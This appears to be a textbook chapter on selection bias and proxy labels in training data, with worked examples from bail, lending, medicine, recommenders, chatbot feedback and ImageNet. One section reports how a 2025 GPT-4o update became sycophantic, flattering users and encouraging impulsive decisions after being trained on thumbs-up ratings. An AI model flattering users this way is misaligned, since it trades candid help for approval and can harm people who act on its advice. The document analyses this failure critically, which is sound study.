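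The usual advice to give a model as much information as possible can also be wrong when the recorded outcome is biased. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* considers a model that predicts arrest when the real concern is crime. If police concentrate patrols in certain districts, a defendant's address will help to predict arrest. But if the address has little to do with actual offending, including it moves the score away from the true risk. Leaving it out would make the model less accurate at predicting arrest but more accurate at predicting crime.

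One response is to predict only missed court dates, which courts record the same way for every defendant. The racial gap in the uncorrected New York model was 1.1 points when Arnold and colleagues used missed dates alone, and 2.4 points when they used new arrests alone. Correcting for selection again made little difference to either. But the record of a missed date does not show whether the defendant fled, forgot or could not get time off work. A text-message reminder might be enough for someone who did not flee, and a score that treats all of these defendants alike could lead a judge to jail them all.

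### Rejected loan applicants

Lenders have the same problem when they build a credit score, because they see repayment only from people they lent to. Methods that try to make up for the missing outcomes are called reject inference.

A common approach is to train a model on the borrowers, use it to predict which rejected applicants would have defaulted, add those predictions to the data as if they were real outcomes, and train again. This makes the dataset larger without adding information about rejected applicants. It fails if loan officers rejected people for good reasons they didn't record. The regression methods that Hafer and Marx describe fail in the same case, as does giving more weight to borrowers who resemble rejected applicants.

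Some lenders buy credit bureau data on how rejected applicants handled loans from other companies. The data show real outcomes, but only for applicants whom another lender accepted, and on a different loan. Lenders can also use Heckman's method if something affects approval but not repayment, such as a temporary shortage of funds at one branch.

The problem is harder in one way in automated lending, because a bank that rejects every applicant below a fixed score has no repayment data for those people, and the overlap condition fails. Judges disagree with one another, so nearly every kind of defendant has some chance of release. The bank can restore overlap by lending to a few of the rejected applicants at random. Suppose it would normally reject 3,000 applicants but approves 150 of them by lottery. If 60 default, the estimated default rate among the 3,000 is 40%, give or take eight points,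 and each of the 150 counts twenty times in training. This method requires no assumption about loan officers' judgement. The bank can decide whether the information is worth 60 bad loans, but a court could not so easily justify releasing people by lottery.

### Outcomes that treatment changed

In bail and lending, outcomes are missing for people who were detained or refused a loan. A hospital may know what happened to every patient, but treatment can change those outcomes, so they don't show how patients would have fared without it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard example. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

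Pneumonia patients with asthma really did do better than average, because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. Suppose that 20% of them would die at home and 5% would die in intensive care, compared with 10% of other patients. The model ranks asthma patients as the safest group, so a hospital that used this ranking to send them home instead of to intensive care would raise their risk of death from 5% to 20%.

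As with the cost labels in health care, weighting cannot correct this. The data show how many such patients die with the care they usually get, but the hospital needs to know how many would die without it. An analyst could estimate that risk if some asthma patients had received ordinary care and the records explained why, but not if all of them went to intensive care. Caruana and colleagues recommend models that show the effect of each input separately, so that a doctor can spot an implausible one and remove it. They argue that a neural network trained on the same patients may learn the same pattern without anyone noticing. But the remedy depends on a doctor recognising the mistake, which is easier for asthma than for a pattern nobody has thought about.

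When doctors expect a patient in a coma after cardiac arrest not to recover, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The death is recorded, but no one can tell from it whether the patient would have woken up with continued treatment. If a model counts these deaths as failures to recover, its predictions will partly reflect decisions to withdraw life support, and pessimistic predictions could lead doctors to withdraw it from similar patients in future.

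*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 such patients from one medical centre. For 1,429 of them, withdrawal of treatment or another fatal event, such as organ failure, had made the outcome unknowable. Among the other 1,068 patients, 726 recovered. The recovery rate is 29% if the unknown cases all count as failures, 68% if they are excluded, and 86% if they all count as recoveries.

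To learn about the unknown cases, the researchers used assessments from an earlier study, in which three to five experts read each patient's file and estimated the chance of recovery with continued treatment. They trained one neural network on the known outcomes alone. In others, they added a penalty for departing from the experts' average estimate on the unknown cases and gave more weight to patients known not to have recovered.

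| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate use of expert estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong use of expert estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. The three models rank the known patients about equally well, as measured by AUC, but their predictions for the unknown patients differ widely. The first model's estimates differ from the experts' by 41 percentage points on average, and it gives many of these patients a fairly high chance of recovery. The third model agrees closely with the experts, partly because it gives nearly everyone a low chance, including patients who did recover. Its Brier score is much worse than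 the 0.218 it would get by giving every known patient the same 68% chance.

The models used only basic facts such as age, heart rhythm and an early assessment of the coma, which is probably why they had to trade one goal against the other. If the inputs had included whatever convinced doctors that a patient would not recover, a model could have given high probabilities to one group and low ones to the other.

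Agreement with the experts is also weaker evidence than agreement with outcomes, because the experts belong to the same profession as the doctors who withdrew treatment and may share their pessimism. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the estimates as a record of expert belief. A stronger check would be to find a hospital that continues treatment for much longer, the medical equivalent of a lenient judge, and see how many similar patients wake up there. But patients are not randomly assigned to hospitals, so the comparison would again depend on the information recorded about them.

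## Ratings and clicks: feedback that people choose to give

Users of a music or film site do much of the selecting that a judge does in the bail data. A recommender system, the software that suggests what to play or watch next, often learns from ratings that users chose to give, and most users rate only a small fraction of what the site offers. The target population is every possible pair of user and item, and S equals 1 for the pairs that have a rating. If people mostly rate things they like, the missing ratings will tend to be lower than the recorded ones.

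### Chosen songs and random songs

*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) describes a study that recovered some of the missing ratings on LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. In August and September 2006, the researchers asked 35,786 listeners to rate ten songs each, drawn at random from a set of 1,000. They compared these ratings with those the listeners had already volunteered while listening. The main analysis covers the 5,400 listeners who had volunteered at least ten ratings.

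| Stars | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of random songs | 55% | 23% | 14% | 6% | 2% |
| Chance that a listener volunteers such a rating | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 22.5% |
| Volunteered ratings | 33% | 11% | 17% | 16% | 23% |

The middle row gives the researchers' own estimates. The other two rows are approximate. The first is derived from a simulation in *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) that reproduced the distribution of random ratings, and the third is the first multiplied by the middle row. On average, listeners gave about 1.8 stars to random songs and about 2.9 to songs they had chosen to rate. In about 1,700 cases, someone had rated the same song both ways, and the two ratings agreed well. The difference therefore comes from which songs people rated, not from a change in how they rated them.

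Selection happened in two stages. Listeners could steer the station towards music they liked, and then they chose whether to rate what they heard. In a questionnaire, only 37% said they very often rated songs they felt neutral about, compared with 94% for songs they loved and 78% for songs they hated. So the low figure for one-star songs is probably due mostly to the station seldom playing them.

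Volunteered ratings are also concentrated on popular songs. *Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation* (2023) measured this with the Gini index, which runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for complete concentration. The index was 0.56 for the volunteered ratings and 0.08 for the random ones. Even the random ratings don't represent all music or all listeners, because every song in the set already had at least 500 ratings and the participants chose to join the study.

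Marlin and colleagues then used about 218,000 volunteered ratings to train a model that sorts listeners into groups with similar tastes, and tested it on 50,000 ratings of randomly chosen songs. Its predictions were off by 1.21 stars on average, while predicting one star for every song would have been off by only about 0.8. Allowing more groups made the model fit the volunteered ratings better but the ratings of random songs slightly worse, so a company that tested only on volunteered ratings would have chosen the wrong version.

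When the researchers gave the model the five chances in the table, it could treat a missing rating as a sign that the listener would probably have rated the song low. Its average error fell to 0.71 stars. Much of this gain must come from learning that most songs get low ratings, because 0.71 is not far below the error of the constant prediction.

### Weighting each rating by its chance of being recorded

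Schnabel and colleagues turned this idea into a method that works with many kinds of recommender. Let there be U users and I items, and let δ_ui be the model's loss on user u's rating of item i, such as the squared difference between the predicted and the actual rating. The aim is a low average loss over all pairs:

R = (1/UI) Σ δ_ui

The site can calculate δ only for recorded ratings. If P_ui is the chance that user u's rating of item i enters the data, known as its propensity, then the weighted estimate is

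R_IPS = (1/UI) Σ S_ui δ_ui / P_ui

This is inverse probability weighting applied to the loss. It is right on average because the expected value of S_ui is P_ui, so the expected value of each term is P_ui × δ_ui / P_ui = δ_ui. The propensity can depend on the rating itself, so the method can correct even for a filter like the one on loan repayment.

Suppose 100 users would each give a comedy five stars, a drama three stars and a horror film one star, and two models predict their ratings.

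| | Comedy | Drama | Horror film |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rating | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Chance that a user rates it | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Ratings recorded | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Model A's prediction | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Model B's prediction | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Model A is wrong by three stars about the horror film, and model B by one star about the comedy. Over all 300 pairs, their average errors are 1.00 and 0.33 stars, so B is better. But over the 80 recorded ratings, the averages are 30/80 = 0.38 for A and 50/80 = 0.63 for B, so A looks better in an ordinary test. Weighting counts each horror rating ten times and each comedy rating twice, which gives estimates of (10 × 3 × 10)/300 = 1.00 for A and (50 × 1 × 2)/300 = 0.33 for B.

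Schnabel and colleagues produced the same kind of reversal in a simulation with 944 users and 1,683 films, in which they knew every rating and revealed 5% of them. One set of predictions gave five stars to many films that users would have rated one star. Its true average error was 0.102, but the estimate from the recorded ratings was 0.011. Another set gave five stars to many films that users would have rated four stars. Its true average error was 0.026, but the estimate from the recorded ratings was 0.173. The weighted estimates matched the true error in both cases.

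The same weights can be used in training. The researchers applied them to matrix factorisation, a common technique that gives each user and each item a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. They tested the weighted version on the Yahoo ratings and on a dataset they collected themselves, in which 290 online workers shopped for a coat in a simulated store and then each rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones.

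| Mean squared error on random items | Yahoo songs | Coats |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without weights | 1.891 | 1.202 |
| Trained with weights | 0.989 | 1.093 |

Predicting 1.8 stars for every song in the Yahoo data would have given an error of about 1.1. The model was much worse than that without weighting and slightly better with it. The ratings are hard to predict, since most listeners in the study had given a few dozen at most.

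### Unstable weights and unknown propensities

Large weights make an estimate unstable. In the film example, an average of ten users rate the horror film, but by chance it could easily be six or fourteen, and the estimate of model A's error would then be 0.6 or 1.4 instead of 1.0. Clipping reduces this problem by setting a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 20%, each horror rating counts five times instead of ten, which halves the variation but also moves the average estimate from 1.0 to 0.5. In general, using a value P̂ in place of the true P makes the estimate too low by

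(1/UI) Σ δ_ui (1 − P_ui / P̂_ui)

A gentler remedy, self-normalisation, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of pairs. The estimate is then 0.69 with six horror ratings and 1.24 with fourteen. Self-normalisation adds a small bias but usually reduces the variation. Schnabel and colleagues also prove an error bound which suggests that deliberately overestimating small propensities, as clipping does, can improve a trained model if the reduction in variation outweighs the added bias.

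A harder problem is finding the propensities in the first place. If they depend only on the number of stars, r, then by Bayes' rule

P(rated | r stars) = P(r stars | rated) × P(rated) / P(r stars)

The site's log supplies both terms in the numerator. The denominator is the share of all pairs in which the user would give r stars. Estimating it requires some random ratings, but a small number can be enough. For the Yahoo data, Schnabel and colleagues used about 2,700 random ratings to correct a training set of more than 300,000.

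The biased log cannot replace them because different combinations of opinions and selection can produce the same log, as with the filtered loan records. Marlin and colleagues tried to learn the chances and the listeners' tastes together from the volunteered ratings, even using their earlier estimates as a prior. The resulting model did better than the uncorrected one, but its error never came close to 0.71, apparently because it converged on a solution in which almost every missing rating was two stars.

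Without random ratings, analysts have to assume something about why items get rated. For the coats, the researchers predicted propensities from recorded features such as the shopper's age group and whether the store had promoted the coat. These estimates are correct only if the shopper's opinion of a coat has no further influence on whether they rate it. Many systems use popularity instead, although an item can get few clicks because few people wanted it or because few people saw it. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) points out that one widely used popularity formula can return a "probability" above 1. According to *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026), popularity-based estimates are systematically too low for rarely chosen items, because people also find these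 through friends or by exploring, so these items get too much weight. The paper blends each estimate with one for the whole collection, which can reduce the bias but cannot reveal the true propensities.

### Clicks depend on position

Clicks are far more plentiful than ratings, but they depend on where the site placed the item. The simplest model of this position bias in search results is

P(click) = P(user looks at position k) × P(result is relevant)

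Suppose that 80% of users look at the first result and 20% look at the fifth. The first is relevant to 30% of users and the fifth to 60%. In 100 searches, the first result gets 24 clicks and the fifth gets 12, so a ranking based on clicks would keep them in the wrong order. Dividing each result's click rate by the chance that a user looked at it recovers the 30% and 60%. A search engine can estimate those chances by showing the same results in different positions at random, because a result's relevance doesn't change when it moves.

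Users may also click on a top result simply because they trust the search engine. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a more general model that allows for this:

P(click) = α_k × P(result is relevant) + β_k

Here β_k is the chance of a click on an irrelevant result in position k. If α is 0.7 and β is 0.1 in first place, the first result gets 31 clicks instead of 24, and dividing by 80% would put its relevance at 39%. Subtracting β from the click rate and dividing by α gives the correct figure of 30%. An engine that corrects for position but not for trust will therefore keep favouring whatever it already ranks first. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) criticises most existing methods for combining all such effects into a single propensity, and notes that they typically don't measure how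 much bias remains after reweighting.

### Random exposure and logs that can be reused

A site has one advantage over a pollster or a court, which is that it decides what each user sees. It can choose partly at random, record the probability of each choice at the time, and so know the propensities exactly. Analysts can then use the log to estimate how a different policy would have performed, a technique known as off-policy evaluation. If π(i|u) is the chance that the new policy shows item i to user u, b_ui the recorded chance under the old one, and r_ui the response, then the estimate of the new policy's average response is

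(1/n) Σ r_ui × π(i|u) / b_ui

where n is the number of logged choices.

For example, a site shows a comedy on 900 of 1,000 visits and a documentary on the other 100. The comedy gets 90 clicks and the documentary 20. A proposed policy would show the documentary 80% of the time. To estimate its click rate without trying it on users, each click is weighted by the new probability of showing that film divided by the old one. Each comedy click counts 0.2/0.9 times and each documentary click 0.8/0.1 = 8 times, for a total of 20 + 160 = 180, or an 18% click rate. But if chance had produced 16 or 24 documentary clicks, the estimate would have been 15% or 21%. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) warns that small logged probabilities can dominate such estimates. If the old policy had never shown the documentary, the log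 could not be used to estimate the new policy's click rate.

Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users, released one of the largest public datasets with random exposure. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) describe in *KuaiRand* how the app prepared a pool of 7,583 videos, after removing advertisements and other spam. For about two weeks, each time the app recommended a list of videos to one of the selected users, there was a fixed probability that it would replace one of them with a random video from the pool. It made 1,186,059 such replacements for the 27,285 users in the final dataset, and recorded 12 kinds of response, including likes and viewing time. Viewing time is especially useful because the app records it for everyone who is shown a video, whereas only some viewers press a button.

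Although the videos were chosen at random, the users were not a random sample. The experiment began with over 200,000 people, but the researchers dropped everyone who had seen fewer than ten random videos, which probably left the heaviest users. The pool of random videos is also tiny compared with the 32 million videos in the accompanying log of normal recommendations. Smaller datasets have other gaps. Open Bandit, for instance, has 2.7 million random showings but only 80 items and no user identities.

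The experiment appears to have inconvenienced users only modestly. Each saw about 43 random videos on average, or roughly 0.4% of the videos the app showed them over a month, and they could skip a dull one in seconds. But the users did not know about the experiment, and the paper does not report whether the random videos made them use the app less. A random result would do more harm in a search for medical advice. A site can reduce the harm by randomising only among items that already seem suitable, although the log then contains no data on how users respond to the rest. It can also give promising items a higher chance of being shown, as one of the two policies in Open Bandit does, but the unlikely items then have small propensities, which make their estimates unstable. The alternative is usually an A/B test, which gives different versions of a system to different groups of users. An A/B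 test compares two policies more directly, but every new policy needs a new test, while a random log can be used to screen many.

### Who rates chatbots, and on what questions

Developers also use feedback to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a chatbot's responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the chatbot is trained further to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Any selection in the ratings therefore affects the reward model and, through it, the chatbot.

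Outsiders can rarely examine that selection. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Public datasets show how much the source matters. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, with those from WildChat, whose users got free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their logs. The WildChat conversations were longer and closer to everyday use, with longer, more complex instructions and fewer odd or ill-defined requests.

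The PRISM dataset, used earlier to test how well a graded sample represents a chatbot's responses, also records who gave each rating. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through an online platform that pays participants. These included 300 people each from Britain and the United States, matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants chose their own questions in 8,011 conversations and rated the responses of 21 models on a sliding scale. Some conversations were open-ended, while others had to be about the participant's values or a controversial subject. All participants spoke English, and the sample still leaned towards White, Western and educated people.

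Participants' backgrounds influenced what they asked about. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region did. After accounting for the type of conversation, 11% of the tested links between identity and topic were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

The choice of raters and questions also changed the ranking of the models. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, Meta's Llama 7B seven places lower among people in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher among people in Africa. The open model Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but not in open-ended conversations, and the reverse was true of Claude 2. Some of the regional shifts may be noise, because even random samples of 100 people did not reliably separate the top ten models.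 When Kirk and colleagues applied the same ranking method to Chatbot Arena's data, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly better there than in PRISM. The raters, their questions and their incentives all differed, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most. PRISM also limited responses to about 50 words, which may have put some models at a disadvantage.

The researchers then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. The model chosen by 100 American men was usually worse for the American sample as a whole than the one chosen by a representative group of 100. When 100 White Americans chose, the average rating across the whole sample was higher than with a representative group, but non-White participants were worse off. The average for a target population can therefore improve while part of that population does worse. Weighting can correct the mix of raters but doesn't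 resolve their disagreements. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the four they saw.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released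 it because users in A/B tests seemed to like it.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have two separate problems. The first is that most people never press either button, so the ratings come from a self-selected minority. The second is that a thumbs-up shows that a response pleased someone at the time, which is only a proxy label for whether the response was good for them. To see how these problems differ, suppose that 100 users get a flattering answer, which pleases 80 of them, and another 100 get a candid one, which pleases 60. Pleased users press thumbs-up 5% of the time, and displeased users press thumbs-down 10% of the time.

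| | Pleased | Displeased | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering answer | 80 | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Candid answer | 60 | 40 | 3 | 4 |

Selection lowers the approval rates from 80% and 60% to 67% and 43%, but the flattering answer still has the higher rate. The odds ratio stays at 2.67, as it did under the repayment filter. Collecting feedback from every user would therefore not have removed the reward for flattery. Selection could make the problem worse if flattered users were especially likely to press thumbs-up, or if people who want approval rated more often than others.

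The evidence points mainly to the proxy label. OpenAI writes that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. Its A/B tests also looked good, and they tracked usage patterns, which include people who never press a button. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But neither post gives figures on who pressed the buttons or on which responses, so it is unknown how much selection contributed.

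The two problems need different remedies. Asking for a rating in randomly chosen conversations would reduce selection bias if most people answered. Fixing the label requires measuring something other than a thumbs-up. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before release, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better label, but it is still a proxy, since a person can remain happy with bad advice for a long time.

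### Correcting the selection in preference data

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 adapt the methods for recommenders to chatbots. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, use actions such as copying a response. Someone who copies an answer probably liked it, but someone who doesn't may have liked it too. Users often copy a good factual answer, but they seldom copy a reply in casual conversation however much they enjoy it. The method assumes that a copy occurs only if the user is satisfied and is also inclined to act:

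P(copy) = P(satisfied) × P(acts)

It trains one model for each factor and uses them to interpret the responses that nobody copied. If the models estimate a 60% chance that a factual answer satisfies the user and a 50% chance that a satisfied user copies it, then the chance that the user was satisfied but didn't copy it is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 30%, and the chance of no copy at all is 70%. An uncopied answer therefore has a 30/70 = 43% chance of being satisfactory, and the next round of training treats it as 43% positive and 57% negative. If a satisfied user has only a 5% chance of copying, as might be true in casual conversation, the figure is 59%, barely below the original 60%.

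On three public datasets, reward models trained this way explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in users' true preferences, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% for models trained by treating every uncopied response as bad. But these datasets contain explicit ratings, and the researchers simulated the decision to copy, so the results don't show how well the method handles real behaviour. The proof that the method is unbiased also assumes the estimated probabilities are correct, and only the product of the two factors can be estimated from the log. As with the Yahoo ratings, satisfaction reports from a small random sample of users could separate the two.

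Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CausalRM*, consider users who mainly rate responses they feel strongly about, and reweight the ratings using the estimated probability that each would be given. ChatGPT's comparison mode comes closer to addressing this bias by design, because the company decides when to show a user two answers and ask which is better. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that users have no obligation to choose carefully, and proposes a statistical model of how they behave when comparing answers. People can also ignore the request, so the company would still have to compare those who answer with those who don't.

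Other work changes what the reward model learns from existing judgements. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that people chose the longer of two responses 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets, and that reward models turn this mild tendency into a strong link between length and reward. The paper reweights the comparisons to weaken the link, much as developers rebalance X-rays when the hospital an image came from predicts disease. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested several such features, including flattery, by adding one at a time to a response. Preference models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of these tests. The paper's remedy is to add training pairs that mark the altered response as worse. Both methods require someone to identify the unwanted feature first, and a developer who penalises length too heavily may also penalise answers that are longer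 because they are more complete.

Many teams have another language model judge responses instead of using human feedback. This avoids the selection bias of voluntary feedback, but it also loses information that only users have. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared responses that a model had revised with and without seeing the user's feedback. The revisions made without feedback fixed the problem less often, yet the automated judge preferred them in most settings.

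## Photographs from the web: ImageNet, its repetition and designed alternatives

Most image datasets begin with photographs that people took and put online for their own reasons. Developers can collect these cheaply but have little control over what the pictures show. The best-documented example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs started at Princeton University that became the standard benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s.

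### Making ImageNet

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that "husky" comes under "working dog" and "dog". WordNet has about 80,000 groups of nouns, and the team hoped to find 500 to 1,000 images for most of them. The first version had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, from 12 branches of the hierarchy such as mammals, vehicles and furniture. Using WordNet left out anything for which English has no noun, and the first version also left out every branch the team had not yet reached.

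The researchers then typed each category's synonyms into search engines, which the project's poster, ImageNet (2009), lists as Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. Each engine returned at most about a thousand images per query, so they added words from the parent category ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidates per category on average. A photograph had to be online and rank highly for one of these queries to become a candidate, so one with a caption only in Hindi or Swahili had little chance of being included.

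Only about 10% of image search results show what the user asked for, so the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the candidates. Several workers saw each image next to a definition and said whether it showed the object. They kept voting until the probability that it did passed a set threshold, which took more votes in some categories than in others. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that an image showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. In a later check of 80 categories, 99.7% of the accepted images had the right label.

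That figure describes only the images that passed the vote. A photograph of a cat half hidden under a sofa is less likely to pass, so voting favours images that are easy to recognise. If such images are also easy for models, a model's accuracy on ImageNet will be higher than its accuracy on all photographs of the same objects.

The benchmark that most people call ImageNet uses 1,000 of the full dataset's categories, chosen by the organisers of an annual competition. According to *Datasets*, a textbook chapter, 118 of these are breeds of dog and only three are kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. The reasons for the exact choice are unclear, but researchers at the time wanted to test models on many similar categories, and dog breeds suited that purpose.

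### Repeating the process

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They gathered candidate images uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals, and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same task. At least ten workers saw each image, and its selection frequency is the share of them who selected it as showing the named object. The researchers included some original images in the same tasks to measure both sets the same way. For each category, they then picked ten new images whose selection frequencies were distributed like those of the originals.

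On average, models were 11.8 percentage points less accurate on the new images. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the deep learning boom, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 images, chance could explain a difference of only about one point.

One possible explanation was that researchers had spent years adjusting their models to the same test images. The newest models should then have lost the most. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and their scores closely followed the line

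new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

so each point gained on the old test set was worth slightly more than a point on the new one. This makes overfitting an unlikely main cause, although it can't rule out a form that costs every model the same amount.

Recht and colleagues also assembled two easier test sets from the same candidates.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
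|---|---|---|
| To match the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with a frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest frequencies in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from Flickr, yet the choice between them changes accuracy by about 14 points, as much as the range among all the tested neural networks that improved on AlexNet. The first row is puzzling because the original images had an average selection frequency of 71%, so the matched set should have been about as easy as the original.

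### Why matching on votes failed

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching procedure. Ten votes give a noisy estimate of the share of people who would select an image, so images with the same score can have different true shares on average in different collections.

Suppose there are two kinds of image, clear ones that 90% of people would select and unclear ones that 50% would select. The images in the original test set have already passed a vote, so most of them are clear, while most of the new candidates are unclear. Ten people vote on each image, and we look at the images that get exactly eight votes.

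| | Original set | New candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 800 | 300 |
| Unclear images | 200 | 700 |
| Clear images with 8 votes out of 10 | 155 | 58 |
| Unclear images with 8 votes out of 10 | 9 | 31 |
| True selection frequency of images with 8 votes | 88% | 76% |

In the original set, an image with eight votes is nearly always a clear one that happened to get slightly fewer votes than usual. Among the candidates, about a third of images with eight votes are unclear ones that happened to get more than usual. Replacing an original image with a candidate that has the same score therefore tends to make the test harder. This is regression to the mean. When a measurement is noisy, the true value tends to be closer to the group's average than the measured value is.

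If we match the whole distribution of votes in this example, 69% of the images in the copy are clear, compared with 80% in the original. Both sets have a recorded selection frequency of 82%, but the copy's true frequency is 78%. A model that recognises 90% of clear images and 30% of unclear ones would score 78% on the original and 72% on the copy, although its accuracy on each kind of image is the same in both sets.

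Engstrom and colleagues derive a formula for a simple case. They assume that true selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β among the candidates and α + 1 and β in the original set. If n people vote on each image, the copy's true frequencies are distributed as a mixture of the two:

copy = n/(n + α + β) × original + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × candidates

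When α and β both equal 2, ten votes per image give a copy that is 71% like the original and 29% like the unfiltered candidates. Forty votes per image raise the similarity to the original to 91%, but no finite number of votes raises it to 100%.

Recht and colleagues could not have detected this problem from the votes they used for matching, because they had chosen images to make those votes agree. Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 workers per image. The original images averaged a selection frequency of 85.2% and the copies 80.7%, whereas in the first votes the copies had been two points ahead. Both figures rose, probably because the new study screened its workers. The old data also fit the explanation, since the loss of accuracy grew from 12 points to 14 when the researchers repeated the matching with only five of the original votes per image.

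They then estimated how models would have scored on the copy if its images had been as easy to recognise as the originals.

| Method | Remaining gap in accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting the copy by the 40 new votes | 5.7 points |
| The same, with an estimate of the bias left by using only 40 votes | 4.6 points |
| A statistical model of the true selection frequencies | 3.6 points |

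The last estimate has a margin of error of 1.5 points, so matching accounts for roughly 8 of the 11.7 points. Part of the remainder may have a similar cause, because the original images had passed two rounds of voting, held several years apart under standards that may have changed, while the new images had passed only the second. The correction also lowers the slope of the line between old and new accuracy from about 1.1 to 1.01, with a margin of error of 0.09. The evidence that better models lose less is therefore weak, though there is still no sign that they lose more.

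The corrected gap of 3.6 points measures only how much worse models do on new images that are as easy as the old ones. When people use a model to identify objects with their phones, nobody screens the photos for clarity first, so the 14-point range between the three test sets is more informative for that use.

### Guessing which dataset an image came from

In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros proposed a test of whether image datasets represent the same visual world. They trained a model to identify the dataset each image came from. If all the datasets were random samples from one population, no model could beat chance on new images, but theirs did so easily on 12 datasets then in wide use.

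Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three much larger collections: YFCC (100 million photographs from Flickr), CC (12 million images from across the web) and DataComp (a billion images from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages). A neural network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, where guessing would give 33.3%. Twenty machine learning researchers, who had unlimited time to look through the labelled training images, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He divided images from YFCC at random into three sets, and a network trained to tell them apart did no better than chance on new images.

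The result shows that the three collections differ systematically, so at most one of them can represent any given population. It does not show which one comes closest to doing so, or whether the differences would affect a model trained for another task. A network can identify a source from traces unrelated to what a picture shows, as networks did with hospitals in the chest X-ray studies.

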